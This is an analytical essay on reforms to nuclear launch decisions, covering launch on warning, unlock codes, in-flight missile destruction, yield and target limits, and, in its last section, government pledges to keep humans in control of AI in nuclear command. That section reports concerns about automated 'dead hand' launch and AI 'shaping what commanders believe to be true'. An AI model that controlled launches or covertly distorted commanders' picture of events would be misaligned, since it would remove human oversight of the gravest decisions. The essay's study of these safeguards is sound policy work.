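Reformers worry that a president might start a nuclear war without good reason, or might respond to an attack that is not happening. The reforms that would best prevent one of these mistakes generally do little to prevent the other.

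| Reform | Time it adds | Mistake it could catch | Mistake it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | A few hours between order and launch | A reply to a false warning | An unjustified first strike |
| Certification by two cabinet members | Perhaps minutes, but none during an attack | A forged or illegal order to strike first | A reply to a false warning |
| Congressional consent for first use | Perhaps hours for a small group, days for a declaration of war | An unjustified first strike | A reply to a false warning |
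| Consent of two successors for any launch | Perhaps minutes, if they can be reached | A rash order of either kind | An error that all three people believe |
| No launch on warning | At least until warheads would have landed | A reply to a false warning | An unjustified first strike |

Advocates give few figures for how long certification or consent would take, so those entries are estimates.

### A response the president can cancel

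*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes an option called "decide under attack". Winnefeld, a retired admiral who used to command NORAD, thinks much of the danger comes from the belief that a president must either launch at once or do nothing. Under his proposal, the president could order submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles to strike a few hours later. The president would cancel the order before anything had launched if the warning proved false. If the attack was real and killed the president, the strike would go ahead.

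The proposal addresses the two outcomes Winnefeld most wants to avoid, failing to answer a real attack and launching on a false warning. He expects the objection that bombers already offer this option because they can turn back. He answers that bombers are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert, and might not survive or stay in contact.

Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, support a delay partly because warning systems could be hacked. An enemy might hide real missiles from the system, and terrorists might make it show missiles that don't exist to start a war between other countries. A delay of a few hours would leave time for other sensors, or the absence of any explosion, to expose a false attack.

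Winnefeld's reasoning resembles the defence of Perimeter as a safety device, since a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow can wait. He stresses that his option would not be automatic, because a president would have to order the strike and could still stop it. After the order, though, the strike would go ahead unless somebody cancelled it, and a submarine crew that did not receive the cancellation would fire.

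Winnefeld sees only one remaining risk, an extremely unlikely combination of a false warning, a launch order, and the loss of either the whole command system or a president with no successor at hand. That is reasonable if these events are independent, but an attacker could cause several at once. Falcone and colleagues concede that someone might fake an attack on several systems, wait for the president to order a response, and then cut communications. They reply that other communications would still work because no bombs would have fallen.

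Designers could reverse the default, so that crews needed a second message before firing. A lost message would then prevent a launch instead of allowing one. But an enemy who killed the president before he or she sent the second message might escape retaliation, the danger Winnefeld's version is meant to remove.

A president might also give a delayed order more readily than an immediate one. If a president would launch at once in 1 per cent of convincing false alarms but give a delayed order in 10 per cent, the delayed option would still be safer as long as fewer than one in ten cancellations failed. If one in 1,000 failed, the risk of a mistaken launch would be 100 times lower than with immediate launch.

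This benefit depends on the president choosing to wait. Winnefeld would still allow immediate launch when the president is certain of the attack. But people can be wrongly certain, as Zbigniew Brzezinski was when he waited to tell Jimmy Carter about Soviet missiles that did not exist.

### Requiring other people to agree

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes two checks before the United States could use nuclear weapons first. The defence secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do it.

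They argue that certification would protect presidential power as well as limit it. At present, officers who thought an order was irrational might disobey it without clear legal backing, which would damage civilian control of the military. Certification would give officers good reason to obey a certified order and firm legal grounds to refuse an uncertified one. The checks would also help guard against a forged order from a hacker or a rogue aide.

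Betts and Waxman answer the objection that certification would take too long by exempting "conditions of enemy attack". But a false warning looks like an enemy attack, so the exemption would remove the checks when a mistaken launch is most likely. This flaw matters less for their purpose, since they were mainly concerned with a president who starts a nuclear war.

Blair proposes stricter checks on first use. A group of senior legislators would vote on the strike, though in an emergency only the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore would vote. The defence secretary would then have to agree that the strike served the national interest, and the attorney general would have to agree that it was legal. Blair would also route the order through senior civilians and commanders so that they could stop an illegitimate order before it reached the launch crews.

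Whitlark (2019) notes that Congress has considered a larger role for itself since at least 1972, when Senator William Fulbright tried to bar the president from using nuclear forces without a declaration of war. Whitlark, who opposes such limits, describes more recent bills in *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*. These would require a declaration of war that explicitly authorised nuclear use, unless the president had determined that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack. Here too, a president who sincerely believed a false warning could launch without asking anyone. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair also points out that a war can last for years, so a president might make an ill-conceived nuclear decision long after Congress had declared war.

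Such a law might also not bind the president. Waxman told Blair that strong arguments support Congress's power to restrict first use, but that the Justice Department would probably disagree. American courts generally leave such disputes to the president and Congress. A president might also sign the law while reserving the right to ignore it. Just Security's *2022 Update* (2022) reports that Congress had still not acted more than a year after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, which led to alarmed conversations between the Speaker and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff about the president's control of nuclear weapons.

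The Union of Concerned Scientists proposes that the president need the consent of two other people in the line of succession, such as the vice president and the Speaker, for every launch, including a reply to an apparent attack. If the war room could not reach them, the president could still decide alone. Blair doubts that this would help much during a warning, because the two would be judging the same data as the president in the same few minutes. They might calm a president who was panicking, but all three could believe a convincing false alarm.

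All the checks on first use would matter more if the Pentagon adopted the regional nuclear options it has been discussing, because a president might order one before an opponent had used any nuclear weapons.

### The case for prompt launch, and the replies

Harold Brown defended launch on warning by arguing that it would deter an attack on the silos. A newer defence comes from a 2019 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research institute. According to Blair, the study finds value in the risk that a rushed president would overreact, because it would make Russia less sure that it could keep a nuclear war limited or force the United States to back down.

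Blair replies that this risk threatens Americans as well as Russians. He cites a retired general who stood beside Carter during an exercise. In that exercise, Carter angrily ordered a massive counterattack in response to a limited Soviet strike, which made it almost certain that the Soviet Union would fire everything it had held back.

Saving the silo missiles is a weaker reason to launch quickly than it used to be. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of these missiles would probably survive a first strike. Many Russian silos would be empty by then, so the United States could have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack. There is even less reason to hurry submarine launches. In Blair's timetable, submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian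 warheads have already landed.

The plans for a quick launch also included weapons that were not in danger. The National Security Archive reports that Brown and others first supported an option that used only land-based missiles. Strategic Air Command later convinced him that meeting the war plan's objectives would also require bombers and submarine missiles. William Odom pointed out another military drawback of haste, that explosions from the first wave could destroy American missiles arriving later.

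The best argument for prompt launch is that a president might be unable to order a launch later. When Blair was a missile officer, he and his colleagues doubted that anyone in authority would survive an attack and get an order out. Their best hope was a command aircraft that trailed a three-mile antenna, which tended to jam. Studies also predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could disable the aircraft's electronics within minutes. Engineers have since fixed some of these problems, but Blair still thought in 2020 that the command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, even though submarines can stay at sea for months.

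He concludes that the United States should end launch on warning and build a command system that could survive an attack. He expects this to raise annual spending on command and warning from $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more. With such a system, a president could take days or even weeks to decide. But if the government ended launch on warning long before the new system was ready, it might have no dependable way to retaliate.

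Even so, launch on warning would help mainly against land-based missiles. Blair thinks an attack from submarines near the coast would leave too little time for it.

Blair and colleagues would also change the weapons so that nobody could launch them on warning. Maintenance crews would switch off the launch circuits in the silos, and submarines at sea would operate so that they needed 24 to 72 hours of preparation before firing. The Defense Department has objected that in a crisis both sides would race to make their weapons ready again, and that the faster side might be tempted to strike. The posture review answers that getting ready first would gain nothing if the other side could still retaliate a day or more later. This is persuasive if the command system would survive as well as the weapons, but Blair doubts that the present one would.

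Several presidents have disliked launch on warning but kept it. Obama told the Pentagon in 2013 to rely on it less while keeping it available. Blair wrote in January 2020 that this guidance was still in force.

### A limited strike can leave more weapons unlocked

Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) argue in *Right of Launch* that a president who orders a small strike may also unlock other weapons, perhaps without realising it.

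For a limited strike, the war room can send a selective unlock code, which lets crews fire only particular missiles at particular targets. However, a president who is about to board a helicopter and might lose contact has reason to authorise further strikes in advance, in case a missile fails or a target survives. The president might even release the universal unlock code, which would let crews launch every land-based and submarine missile.

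Once that code had been released, Strategic Command or the Pentagon could order more strikes without asking the president again. So could a submarine crew that had lost contact with its commanders. After firing one missile, a submarine can pause and resume firing later without repeating the whole launch checklist.

Withdrawing this authority would be slow. The National Security Agency would have to issue new codes, and staff would have to take them, along with equipment, to every missile base and submarine. Changing the codes at a land-based missile base often takes a full day, and a submarine may need days or weeks to return to port. By then, a limited nuclear war could have ended or grown into a larger one.

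A cap on the size of a response therefore needs a matching cap on what the codes can launch, and a way to reset the codes after each order. This would be especially important after a mistaken launch, when Washington might be trying to convince Moscow that one missile was an error while its own crews still had the codes to fire hundreds more.

Blair and colleagues identify reasons why a president might release the universal code, but do not show that a president would do so. A government could require every limited order to carry only a selective code, and any later strike to have a new order. This would make the cap firmer, but if an attack killed the president after the first strike, crews might have to wait for a successor to establish authority.

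They conclude that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes, because no system can provide both flexibility in war and complete protection against unauthorised launches. Their argument shows that a president who ordered a limited strike might unlock more weapons than the strike required. It does not show that large responses are safer, because an order for an all-out strike would unlock at least as many weapons.

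The proposal concerns strikes that a president orders. An automated response would raise the same problem, because the system would need access to the codes for every weapon it might fire. Designers who wanted to limit the system would have to prevent it from accessing the universal code.

### Whether infrastructure targets leave more time

In their 2018 posture review, Blair and colleagues argue that the choice of targets affects how much a president has to hurry. An enemy can fire its missiles or move them, so a plan to destroy them works best if carried out quickly. Striking refineries and power plants is less urgent because they stay in place. They estimate that American planners have 905 priority aimpoints in Russia, China and North Korea, of which 460 are nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Their plan would drop those 460 and keep the other 445, which cover leadership and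 industry.

Infrastructure targets do not require a quick strike, but a president may be in a hurry for other reasons. Soviet planners also meant to strike the American economy in retaliation, yet they built their command system for speed because they feared losing their missiles and leaders. Knowing that factories would stay in place did not reduce that fear.

Blair and colleagues propose to deal with these other pressures separately, by scrapping the silo missiles, relying on submarines and strengthening the command system. A government could do all of that and still aim at military targets. Changing the targets would mainly remove the advantage of striking before the enemy launched its missiles. It might also make Russia less afraid of losing its missiles to an American first strike, and so less inclined to launch on warning itself. But Russia would have to believe the targets had changed,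 and American crews can retarget all 400 land-based missiles in seconds.

Some of the retained targets might also be urgent. The 445 aimpoints include 153 for leadership. The people inside a command bunker can leave, so a planner who wanted to kill them would have a reason to strike early.

The harm to civilians could be enormous, since many of these targets are in or near cities. The review argues, as part of its case for deterrence, that the "annihilation of scores of cities" would deter any rational leader. It also concedes that neither this plan nor the existing one is clearly easier to defend legally. To reduce the harm, a president could begin with remote targets, such as the leadership bunker at Mount Yamantau in the Urals, or use only conventional weapons at first.

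There is no estimate of deaths from this plan to compare with the studies of attacks on silos, which can themselves kill millions. If a strike on infrastructure killed five times as many people as one on silos, the plan would reduce expected direct deaths only if it made mistaken launches less than one-fifth as likely. It could do so if the president really waited for warheads to land, since none of the four well-known false alarms involved a nuclear explosion. But waiting would prevent the same mistakes if the targets were silos. The worst arrangement would be to aim at infrastructure and still launch on warning, because a false alarm could then destroy cities.

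### The failsafe review

In nuclear policy, "failsafe" refers to safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a weapon. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, uses the term broadly to cover technical devices, limits on the president's sole authority and a policy of no first use.

The former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led a US failsafe review at the end of the Cold War. Andreasen says her commission authorised more than 50 steps in 1992. The government has released only a redacted version of the commission's final report, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). There is good evidence that the Pentagon added coded locks to missile submarines as a result, and at least one public statement that it clarified procedures for emergency messages, the kind that carry launch orders. Little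 is publicly known about what happened to the commission's other recommendations on command and control.

Thirty years later, Congress required a new independent review in the defence authorisation act for 2022, and told the Pentagon to run it in a similar way to the first. The Biden administration said the review would cover nuclear weapons, the command system and the sensors that warn of an attack. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the aim is to find ways to prevent unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons, including use caused by a false warning. NTI wanted the review to recommend changes in policy and procedure as well as technical repairs.

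The review ended in 2024, and officials briefed Congress on it, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. NTI does not report the review's findings or recommendations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers considered a delayed response, certification of orders or an end to launch on warning, or whether the Pentagon has changed anything as a result.

NTI has since encouraged other nuclear-armed states to review their own systems, and has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. A government can review its systems without a treaty or inspections, and without telling its rivals what it finds.

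## Safeguards built into missiles and warheads

Procedures for slowing a launch work only if people follow them when frightened, but engineers can make some limits harder to ignore by building them into the weapons. Most of the safeguards now in use protect against technical accidents and unauthorised launches. If a president ordered a launch on a false warning, stopping it after the missiles had left would require a way to disable them in flight, which the United States has never installed on its armed missiles.

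### Aiming at the ocean by default

In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that their countries would stop keeping strategic missiles aimed at targets by 30 May 1994. Britain and Russia made a similar agreement a month later. A missile's computer can store several targets, and the United States had routinely set its missiles to a target from the war plan. The White House (1994) said that three of the four American missile types would now hold no targets. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had older computers that needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so crews would set those missiles to areas of ocean.

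This could help with an accident like one in January 1984. According to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, a guidance computer in a Minuteman III malfunctioned, and the command centre received a message that the missile was starting to launch by itself. The missile carried three warheads and had a target in Russia. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid to hold it in. The officer in charge later denied that there had been any real danger. If such a missile launched today, it should fall in the sea, but Russian satellites could still detect it, and Russian officers might not wait to see where it landed.

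Russia's side of the agreement seems to have been weaker. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told Congress that Russia had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. The General Staff could use a computer network to re-aim every silo missile at the United States in ten seconds. A missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target.

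Blair agreed that an American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean. If he was right about both countries, the agreement protected only Russians from an accidental launch by the other country. Russia had told Washington that its measures were comparable, but the agreement included no way to check this.

Supporters valued the detargeting agreement partly as a sign of better relations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). The president made stronger claims for it, and a congressman complained in the Congressional Record (1997) that Clinton had said 130 times that no Russian missiles were pointed at America's children. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* calls the agreement symbolic "detargeting" rather than a binding "nontargeting" agreement, since both countries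 kept detailed plans for striking each other.

Default targets make no difference when a president orders a strike in response to a false warning, because crews enter the real target as part of the launch. Default targets would also do little against a rogue crew, because anyone able to launch an American missile without authorisation could easily retarget it.

### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a person who gets hold of the weapon cannot use it without the code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces had partial control of some of them.

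The locks spread slowly. The physicist Richard Garwin wrote in *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* (1997) that American nuclear weapons had contained them since 1962. But another physicist, Sherman Frankel, had pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that thousands of weapons on American naval vessels still had none. The Navy finished fitting them in about 1997.

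Built-in safeguards provide less protection for missiles than for bombs. Blair and colleagues explain that staff unlock the warheads of silo and submarine missiles before fitting them to the missiles. After that, control depends on the unlock codes that arrive with a launch order and on the two-person rule.

How well such codes prevent unauthorised launch depends on how people set them. Blair said that Strategic Air Command feared it would not have the codes in a war, so it set them to eight zeros in every Minuteman launch centre until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. This does not quite contradict Blair, since the Air Force has never fired a Minuteman in war.

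In Russia, launch crews normally need codes from the General Staff. A CIA report described in material from the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States warned that other command centres might also hold the codes, and that some submarine crews might be able to fire on their own. Blair told Congress that the General Staff could also launch silo missiles by remote control from war rooms around Moscow. Such a launch would bypass the crews, so they could not refuse it.

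Like the two-person rule, coded locks guard against thieves and rogue officers but not against a mistaken order from the president.

### Destroying a missile after launch

When the United States tests a missile, a safety officer can destroy it by remote control if it goes off course. Armed missiles don't carry the device that makes this possible. Frankel thought this was hard to reconcile with a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" a weapon launched by accident. He searched military and industry archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to stop such a weapon.

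In Frankel's design, sensors near the silos and satellites overhead would report every launch to a control centre. If nobody with the authority to do so had ordered the launch, the centre would send a coded signal through satellites to destroy the missile. Destroying it while its engines were still burning would be simplest, but the engines might stop before anyone had decided whether to act. He therefore wanted to be able to destroy the warheads later, near the highest point of their flight.

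Disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the country in its path would still see it coming and might retaliate. Frankel wanted that country to have proof that the warhead had been destroyed. A conventional explosion might not provide it, because a dishonest government could stage one that left the warhead intact. He suggested exploding the warhead in space at a very low yield, so that the country's X-ray detectors could confirm its destruction.

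The main objection to a recall or self-destruct device is that an enemy might learn to send the signal. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, trace this objection to General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, who warned that such a device would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon. At worst, the Soviet Union could have destroyed the whole American missile force in the air.

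Frankel answered the objection in several steps:

- **Guessing.** The destruct code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing the code.
- **Interception.** The missile would generate new codes periodically and send them to the control centre, combined with a random key that only the two of them held. An eavesdropper would learn nothing from the result.
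- **Theft.** Several centres could each hold part of a code, so a spy in one of them could not destroy anything.
- **A disable code.** After an irreversible decision to fight, leaders could send a second code that permanently switched off the destruct receiver.

The arithmetic convincingly shows that the codes would be hard to guess, but the risk of theft is harder to dismiss. One stolen set of codes might disarm many missiles at once, and McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". The disable code comes closest to giving that assurance. But Frankel would not send it after a launch on warning, because leaders would need to keep the option of destroying the missiles, so the missiles would lack this protection when an enemy might really be attacking.

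A president could shorten this period by sending the disable code as soon as nuclear explosions confirmed the attack, if the communication links survived. The government could also fit the device only to silo missiles, where the pressure to launch early is greatest. Submarine missiles would then be unaffected even if someone stole all the codes.

Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, think officials have underestimated modern security. They would set the codes immediately before launch, so that codes stolen earlier would be useless. They want the capability in Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III. Their argument depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's electronics, so they also propose better protection of the chip supply.

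### What in-flight destruction would do for a false alarm

Frankel wrote mainly about accidental and unauthorised launches, but he saw that his system would also change launch on warning. It would give leaders about 20 more minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to find out whether the attack was real.

In Blair's timetable for a Russian attack, American silo missiles launch 22 to 27 minutes after the Russian launch, and the first Russian warheads explode at 27 to 30 minutes. If the American missiles could still be destroyed 20 minutes after they launched, a president could wait at least 12 minutes past the expected time of the first explosions and destroy the missiles if nothing had exploded.

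Russia might not wait that long. Blair told Congress that Russia's procedures required a response within 15 minutes in total. If Russian leaders detected the American missiles, they could fire 37 to 42 minutes after the false alarm began, perhaps only seven minutes after Washington could first notice that nothing had exploded. In those seven minutes, the American president would have to accept that the warning was false, destroy the missiles and convince Moscow that they were gone.

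The system would also have to work very reliably. Suppose each destruct command had a 95 per cent chance of success. A single missile launched by accident would still have a 1 in 20 chance of arriving, and about 20 missiles would arrive after a mistaken launch of 400.

A president might also launch more readily if the missiles seemed recallable. Frankel mentions that leaders might play "chicken" with them but thinks Cold War history makes this unlikely. That history offers limited reassurance, because no leader in those years had missiles that could be destroyed after launch. Frankel also argues that the extra time would make launch on warning more credible and therefore a better deterrent. This is an advantage if the policy is worth keeping, but it could also make governments less willing to give up launch on warning.

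In 1997 Garwin suggested a different design, in which a submarine missile would destroy itself after launch unless the national command had sent an authorisation code. Russia would automatically learn that the code had been sent. The code would go to the submarine or the command headquarters, so the missile would need no radio receiver that an enemy could exploit. This design would stop a rogue crew but not a mistaken order, because the same command would send both the order and the code.

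### Garwin's case for launch under attack

In a 1980 article in International Security, Garwin examined whether launching under attack could solve the problem of vulnerable Minuteman silos. Frankel cites the article for its discussion of post-launch destruction and its effect on launch on warning.

Schaefer (1981), in *‘Launch On Warning’*, a hostile account in a magazine for activist scientists, reports that Garwin then considered launch on warning necessary to deter a Soviet first strike. None of the American land-based missiles would be aimed at silos, so the United States could not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Garwin proposed elaborate safeguards and admitted that an error would still be possible, but thought the policy was worth the risk. Schaefer does not give the number or yield of the warheads in the response.

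In a 1987 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Garwin gave another reason for not targeting silos. He expected that after a first strike, the Soviet Union would be ready to launch its remaining missiles as soon as it detected an American reply. The American missiles would then hit empty silos, as Odom had also warned.

His target limit was therefore nearly the opposite of a rule allowing only military targets. Schaefer says that the version of launch on warning most often discussed at the time aimed at cities. A mistaken launch at cities could have killed far more people than one at silos, so a working destruct system would have been more valuable.

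By 1997 Garwin was writing that launch on warning made inadvertent nuclear war more likely, and that the remedy was to make each side's forces less vulnerable.

### Building in a cap on yield or targets

A government's war plans could limit a nuclear response to using small warheads or striking military targets, but a president could set that limit aside. Building the limit into equipment could make it harder to set aside, though some kinds of equipment are much easier to override than others.

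| Limit | Who could lift it, and how | What an opponent could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean target by default | Crews or a command network, in seconds to minutes | Nothing |
| City targets deleted from the missile's memory | Crews, by entering new coordinates | Nothing |
| Low setting on a warhead with several yields | Anyone with access to the higher settings | Nothing before it explodes |
| Fixed low-yield warhead | Technicians, by replacing it, or a president, by choosing another missile | The number of warheads, if inspections resumed, but not their yield |
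| Submarine kept out of range | The crew, by sailing closer | The submarine's position |

A fixed low-yield warhead such as the W76-2 is the firmest limit on yield, because nobody can raise its yield from a launch centre. But it limits only the missile that carries it. To cap the whole response, a government would have to remove the larger warheads from every missile that could be launched quickly. The many hundreds of older low-yield weapons that Blair and colleagues mention are for aircraft, so a missile force limited to low yields would need many new or converted warheads.

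A warhead with a selectable yield would let a government keep large yields in reserve. The latest American permissive action links can control the yield as well as unlock the weapon. In principle, crews could hold a code for the lowest setting while the president withheld the codes for the others. A worried president could remove this cap by releasing all the codes.

Targets are even harder to fix, since long-range missiles are built to reach many targets and crews can retarget them quickly. Selective unlock codes restrict a missile only until someone sends broader ones. A stricter design might have the missile's computer reject any coordinates outside an approved list, which technicians could change only by visiting the silo.

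Distance is a cruder limit, but harder to override quickly. Garwin suggested having missile submarines patrol out of range of their targets, and replacing some of the missiles' warheads with ballast to shorten their range. He wanted to delay a launch rather than spare cities. The measures would put all distant targets out of reach, both military and civilian.

### What an opponent could verify

A limit on yield or targets can save lives after a mistaken launch even if the other side doesn't know about it. But it can discourage a massive reply only if the other side believes that the incoming warheads are small or will land far from its cities.

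Inspecting a missile's target settings would achieve little, because a crew could change them after the inspectors left. Yield is more permanent in a fixed warhead, but to check it an inspector would need to learn something about the warhead's interior, which is among governments' most closely guarded secrets. Even a successful inspection would not solve the discrimination problem, because it could not show which kind of warhead a missile in flight was carrying.

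It is easier to verify that a missile has not left its silo. Garwin proposed fitting American silo lids with monitors that would signal to Russia every minute or so that the lids were undisturbed. With such signals, Soviet officers in 1983 might have known that the missiles their warning system showed as launched were still in their silos in Montana. Losing the signal during a crisis could itself cause alarm, so the monitors would need several independent links.

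Submarines are harder to monitor because regular radio signals would reveal their location. For submarines under an agreement to stay out of range, Garwin suggested occasional checks. Russia would send a coded request, and within 30 minutes the submarine would come close enough to the surface to answer by satellite. Tiny differences in when the answer reached several satellites would confirm the submarine's position. The check would also tell Russia where to find the submarine, and Garwin asked other experts to suggest remedies for this weakness.

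## Human control of AI in nuclear command

Locks, codes and the two-person rule are designed on the assumption that a person has decided to launch. Since 2022 most nuclear-armed governments have promised that people will continue to make that decision as their armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information that leads up to it. Many specialists now consider AI's role in that information the more serious problem.

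### What governments have promised

In 2021 an American advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommended that nuclear-armed states affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalled on ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd. He thinks the idea got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because the officials had more important things to argue about.

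The Arms Control Association has collected the statements that followed.

| Statement | What people must control | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, for a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
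| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | "Execution of decisions by the President", which must require "positive human actions" | No |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | The whole nuclear field, in which human judgement must "play a decisive role" | Unclear |
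| United States, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes, but more loosely than in 2022 |

The difference between the two promises matters most after a false warning. Suppose software wrongly reports an attack, and a president believes it and orders a reply. The president has kept the promise Biden made with Xi, because a person made the decision. The United States has probably also kept its 2022 promise if officers compared the software's conclusion with the sensor data before it reached the president. If they only passed the conclusion on, lawyers could dispute whether that promise was kept.

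The American statement of May 2026 leaves out the words "all actions critical to", which were in the earlier policy. One person somewhere in the process might therefore be enough to satisfy the new wording. But the Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the change may be only editorial.

Section 1638 applies after a president has decided. An American "dead hand" in automatic mode would conflict with it, because the system would carry out the president's advance choices without anyone acting at the time. But the section is a statement of policy, under which AI "should not" compromise the principle, and it does not address false warnings. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) argued that changeable national policies were inadequate and called for new legislation and international agreements.

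Russia's wording on a decisive human role is loose enough to cover Perimeter. Three officers in a bunker would play such a role if they had to approve the launch, and Moscow might say the same of a leader who only switched the system on. China wrote in November 2025 that people must take "ultimate responsibility", which could refer either to who is blamed or to who decides. Pakistan also supports the principle. The association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea, and North Korean law provides for an "automatic" strike.

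The joint paper of August 2022 never mentions AI, as Shanahan points out, so applying it to AI is an inference, though a natural one. Shanahan and Kimball both say that a draft of an American-led declaration on military AI recommended a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and that the published version dropped this language. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* nevertheless says that the declaration makes this recommendation.

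The promises are also vague about what happens after the first nuclear weapon is used. McGuire insists that a person must make the initial decision, but expects leaders to delegate later ones, some of them possibly to AI. Pranay Vaddi, who appeared with him, imagined a president approving "option 1A" and autonomous weapons then finding and striking the targets, without anyone approving each strike. The United States has no such nuclear weapons, and Vaddi was thinking about 30 years ahead. Such an order would satisfy the promises' wording about the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the president would not know exactly what those weapons would hit.

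### The UN votes and the talks with China

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, noted that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. An earlier committee vote was similar, with 115 in favour, 8 against and 44 abstaining.

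The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the promises that America, China, France and Britain had already made, but asks for more than any of them had promised. It demands human control and oversight of entire command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to tell international forums how they are doing so, as far as national security allows. Three of the four countries voted against the resolution, but a government could object to these additions and still sincerely intend to keep launch decisions human.

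*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection to "a global governance regime" for AI, but that objection concerned a broader resolution on military AI, and the United States had supported a similar one a year earlier. The votes are poor evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch, but they do show that the nuclear-armed states are much less willing to accept outside scrutiny than to make a promise.

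The Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for 2026. In October India told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, as The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports.

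Washington and Beijing went a little further with each other in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi met and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese account added that AI must stay under human control, a much broader and vaguer principle than one limited to nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement, and suggests judging it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to make rivals more transparent to each other.

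In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had established a dialogue on AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

### Why a human decision may not be enough

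Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". According to the Arms Control Association, the phrase used to mean that a person analysed and verified the warning system's reports, dealt with technical faults, and made the launch decision. If AI takes over the analysis and verification, the person deciding whether to launch may have no good way to question the results.

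Shanahan has made the most detailed version of this argument. He was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he is not hostile to military AI. He considers automated launch a grave risk, but one that is well understood and relatively easy to ban. He worries more that AI used elsewhere will give leaders false confidence in what they know. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, told an audience in Washington that the most consequential risks might come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". He warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. He presumably means that people could come to depend on AI for their whole picture of events and have no independent view to compare it with.

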